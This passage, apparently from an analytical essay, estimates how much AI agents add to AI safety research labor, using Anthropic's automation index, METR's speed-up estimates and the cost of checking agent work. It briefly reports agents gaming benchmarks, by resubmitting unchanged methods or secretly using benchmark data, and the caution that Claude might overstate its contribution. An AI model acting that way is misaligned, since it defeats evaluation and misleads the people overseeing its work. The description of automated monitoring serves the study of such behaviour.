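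That comparison unfairly favors the agents. The researchers submitted an idea without being able to test or revise it, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per failure and kept the best. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Two of the three authors also work at Anthropic, whose model did the research.

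They also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve the results. This seems to conflict with the view of safety organisations, which told MATS Research that judgement about promising research directions would matter more as AI takes over routine experiments. But benchmarks had already defined the problem for Chen's agents, and that judgement may matter most in deciding which problems to study.

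Chen's results may not carry over to other kinds of work. In November, Epoch AI announced in *Our latest work* that it had tested six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

It's also unclear how many hours to credit when a study carried out by AI agents fails. If the engineering would have taken a person 300 hours, the agents did 300 human-equivalent hours of engineering but perhaps none of useful research. A human researcher whose study fails still counts as a full FTE, because FTEs measure time put in. Adding human-equivalent hours to FTEs can therefore mix a measure of results with a measure of time. An analyst could discount both kinds of work for failure, or neither, but discounting only the AI work makes human effort look larger than it is.

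### The share of work that AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades the company's AI research and development by level of automation rather than by hours. Epoch AI devised the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does everything without a human. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

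According to Mint, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating, so the index is too high if Claude tends to overstate its contribution.

AI's share of the work can also rise without much more research getting done. Suppose a researcher used to draw two charts a day and now has an agent draw 18 more. AI makes 90% of the charts, but the researcher may learn hardly anything from the extra ones. A participant in a discussion on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure because having AI changes what work a company does. In an earlier post on the same blog, a Redwood Research writer guessed that engineers whose AI tools write 90% of their code are less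 than twice as productive, because the tools make low-value code so easy to produce.

### How much faster the whole goes

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. With p for the share of the original time that AI takes over, and s for how many times faster that part becomes:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If AI does 26% of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the work gets done 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The Next Web reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, because human review became the slowest step as Claude wrote more code.

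But AI also helps with most of the work that it doesn't lead. Suppose 26% of the work takes no time, 10% gets no help, and the remaining 64% goes 1.6 times as fast. The total time is then 0.10 + 0.64 ÷ 1.6, or half of what it was, so the research goes twice as fast. The index is 26% in both cases because it doesn't measure how much collaboration speeds people up.

In its public risk report for August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded two. METR's staff, who read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that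 the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR then published its own estimate on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they conducted about 15 interviews and had access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other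 companies' models gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, so if the rate doubled, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.75. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison.

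Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions, saying the details could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

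Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. Experiments would provide better evidence, but they have become harder to run. METR (2026) recruited 57 developers for a second study of AI's effect on programming, and found that selection effects had made the results unreliable. The speed-up could be much higher for the developers and tasks missing from the study.

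Even an accurate figure for individuals' speed-up wouldn't give the speed-up of research overall, because research also needs compute, data and time for experiments to finish. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast for progress to double. An earlier estimate by Anthropic implied that they would have to work about 40 times as fast. If every further doubling takes the same factor again, a 12-fold gain for individuals means nearly three times the progress on Redwood's guess and 1.6 times on Anthropic's estimate.

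Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used code output instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. He argued that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, but in every model he tried, coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

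To see how far the measures differ, suppose a company has 2,000 people in research and development and runs 30,000 agents, and 12% of the agents' work goes to safety.

| Measure of AI labor | FTE added by AI | FTE for safety | Crowdedness score of the safety part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI leads 26% of the work | 700 | 84 | 8.1 |
| Research goes 1.75 times as fast because of AI | 1,500 | 180 | 7.5 |
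| Agents' running cost, divided by $317,000 | 3,300 | 400 | 6.8 |
| Progress doubles, and that takes five times the labor | 8,000 | 960 | 6.0 |
| Staff are 12 times as productive | 22,000 | 2,640 | 5.2 |
| Each agent counts as one FTE | 30,000 | 3,600 | 4.9 |
| Agents work round the clock | 131,000 | 15,800 | 3.6 |

The first row assumes that 2,000 people do the other 74% of the work, so AI's 26% is equivalent to about 700 more people. The scores span 4.5 points, more than the 4-point gap that 80,000 Hours requires. An ordinary mistake about researchers' pay causes a much smaller error.

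The lower rows are the least believable. If 131,000 extra researchers as good as the existing staff had joined a company of 2,000, progress should have more than doubled, unless they were duplicating one another's work or waiting for compute. The speed-up rows also have a weakness here, because METR measured how fast models improve, and nobody has published a comparable figure for safety research. Safety work could have gained more than capability work because some of it needs only a few thousand dollars of compute, but it could also have gained less because so much of it has no benchmark.

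### The same compute, counted twice

An AI agent's work counts as both labor and compute. The estimate of $710 million a year for Anthropic's safety compute already includes the compute its safety agents use, so adding their running cost would count that compute twice.

The two shares from the sample week limit the size of this overlap. Safety work used 12% of the compute for AI-run research and 6% of the compute for all research and development. AI-run research therefore can't have used more than half of the total, because its safety part alone would then have exceeded 6%. If it used a fifth, safety agents used 2.4% of the total, which is 40% of all safety compute, or about $284 million of the $710 million.

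An analyst who wants to value agents at more than they cost can add only the difference. With G for spending on everything except compute, C for compute, H for agent-hours, v for the value of an agent's hour and c for its cost in compute:

total = G + C + (v − c) × H

If v equals c, the last term vanishes and the agents are simply part of the compute. If v is $150 and c is $4, Anthropic's 3,600 safety agents add about $4.6 billion. Together with the $1.8 billion in grants expected for 2026 and the $710 million of compute, that lowers the crowdedness score from 3.2 to 2.3. (Some grants also pay for compute, so G is a little too high here.)

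For a donor, v should equal c, because she can rent similar agents at similar prices. Cheap AI labor lets the field's existing money buy more research, but it does the same for her next dollar. But if agents can do a new researcher's work, she joins a field that already has far more labor than its human staff provide. If they can't, or if she is good at directing them, she can learn little about her own prospects from a count of agents.

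### The cost of checking the work

The $4 also leaves out the cost of having people check what agents produce. If an agent's hour is as useful as a researcher's, but a researcher paid $150 an hour has to spend ten minutes checking it, the checking costs $25 and brings the total to $29. At that wage, checking costs more than the agent if it takes longer than 1.6 minutes.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost at most $960 in fees. They produced roughly 150 methods for addressing one failure, and paying an expert to spend an hour checking each one would have cost $22,500. The researchers avoided that expense by automating the checks. Before training a model, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper. Other copies of Claude compared the paper with the code and looked for forbidden shortcuts, and the researchers used benchmarks to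 test whether the method worked.

Using these checks, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. In some, for example, agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, or secretly used benchmark data. The checks depend on good benchmarks, though. There is no agreed score for a problem like finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, and an agent's mistake could get past the person checking it.

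The field may have too few experienced people to check much research done by agents. If a fifth of the 604 technical staff counted in 2025 are experienced enough to do this, each spends ten hours a week on it, and checking an hour of agent work takes ten minutes, they can check about 375,000 agent-hours a year. That is 187 FTE of AI labor, costing $1.5 million in fees. Spending more on agents would add nothing until checking got faster, and the same people also supervise newcomers.

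### Agents that improve capabilities

If 12% of AI-run research goes to safety, the other 88% goes mostly to making models more capable. 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort, which excludes this work, and that seems right here. Some capability research does make safety research possible, since the agents in Chen's experiment ran on a commercial model. But counting it for that reason would mean counting nearly all research at AI companies as safety work. Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use alone comes to about $11.9 billion a year, which scores 1.8, so AI safety would then appear to be one of the world's less neglected problems.

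Some work is harder to classify. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safety category includes alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation. Anthropic counted compute that served safety and capability equally as capability, so it calls its 6% and 12% figures conservative. Still, hallucination and obeying instructions hidden in a web page are two of Chen's ten failures, and reducing either also makes a model easier to sell. So the safety work that agents have done best so far is work that companies have commercial reasons to do anyway.

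Capability agents also change how much safety work the world needs. If the whole industry improved its models twice as fast while 1,100 safety staff worked at their old pace, the staff would still supply 1,100 person-years a year, but only 550 for each step of progress that used to take a year. An analyst could report the pace of capability progress beside the yearly total. Subtracting the capability agents from the total would be wrong, for the same reason that opponents' campaign spending shouldn't reduce a total for political work.

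### Counting AI labor that doesn't exist yet

If AI systems will soon do most safety research, the field may be less neglected than its current size suggests. For example, it is hardly worth a researcher's month in 2026 to find a training method that an agent could find for $130 in 2028. 80,000 Hours allows for future effort in principle, and for some kinds of work the total effort accumulated so far matters more than the effort added this year.

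The trend gives this argument some support. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment.

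Suppose 1,500 people work on safety for two more years, and AI systems then do the work of 130,000 full-time people for one year before the results are needed. Counting the AI labor raises the total from 3,000 person-years to 133,000, and makes an extra person-year of human work look about 44 times less valuable.

Most of the 130,000 probably shouldn't count. If only 12% works on safety, 15,600 remain. If people can check the results in time for only a fifth of that work, 3,120 remain. If there is an even chance that the systems are trustworthy enough to rely on, the expected figure is 1,560. The total is then 4,560, and an extra person-year is worth about a third less. The inputs are invented, but each discount reflects a real limitation. Labor from very capable systems is also available only once those systems exist, when they may already be dangerous.

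Like the pledges of 2021, future AI labor is a forecast, and a company can withdraw it. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations in July, and it could do the same with agents that do safety research. If people leave problems for AI systems to solve and the systems turn out to be unreliable, nobody will have done the work. A yearly total should therefore include only the AI labor that safety researchers used that year.

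Someone choosing what to work on can still take the forecast into account. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. If that continues, a good benchmark for a failure that nobody can measure today could make thousands of later agent-hours useful, while another training method designed by people for a failure that already has good benchmarks might be out of date within a year.
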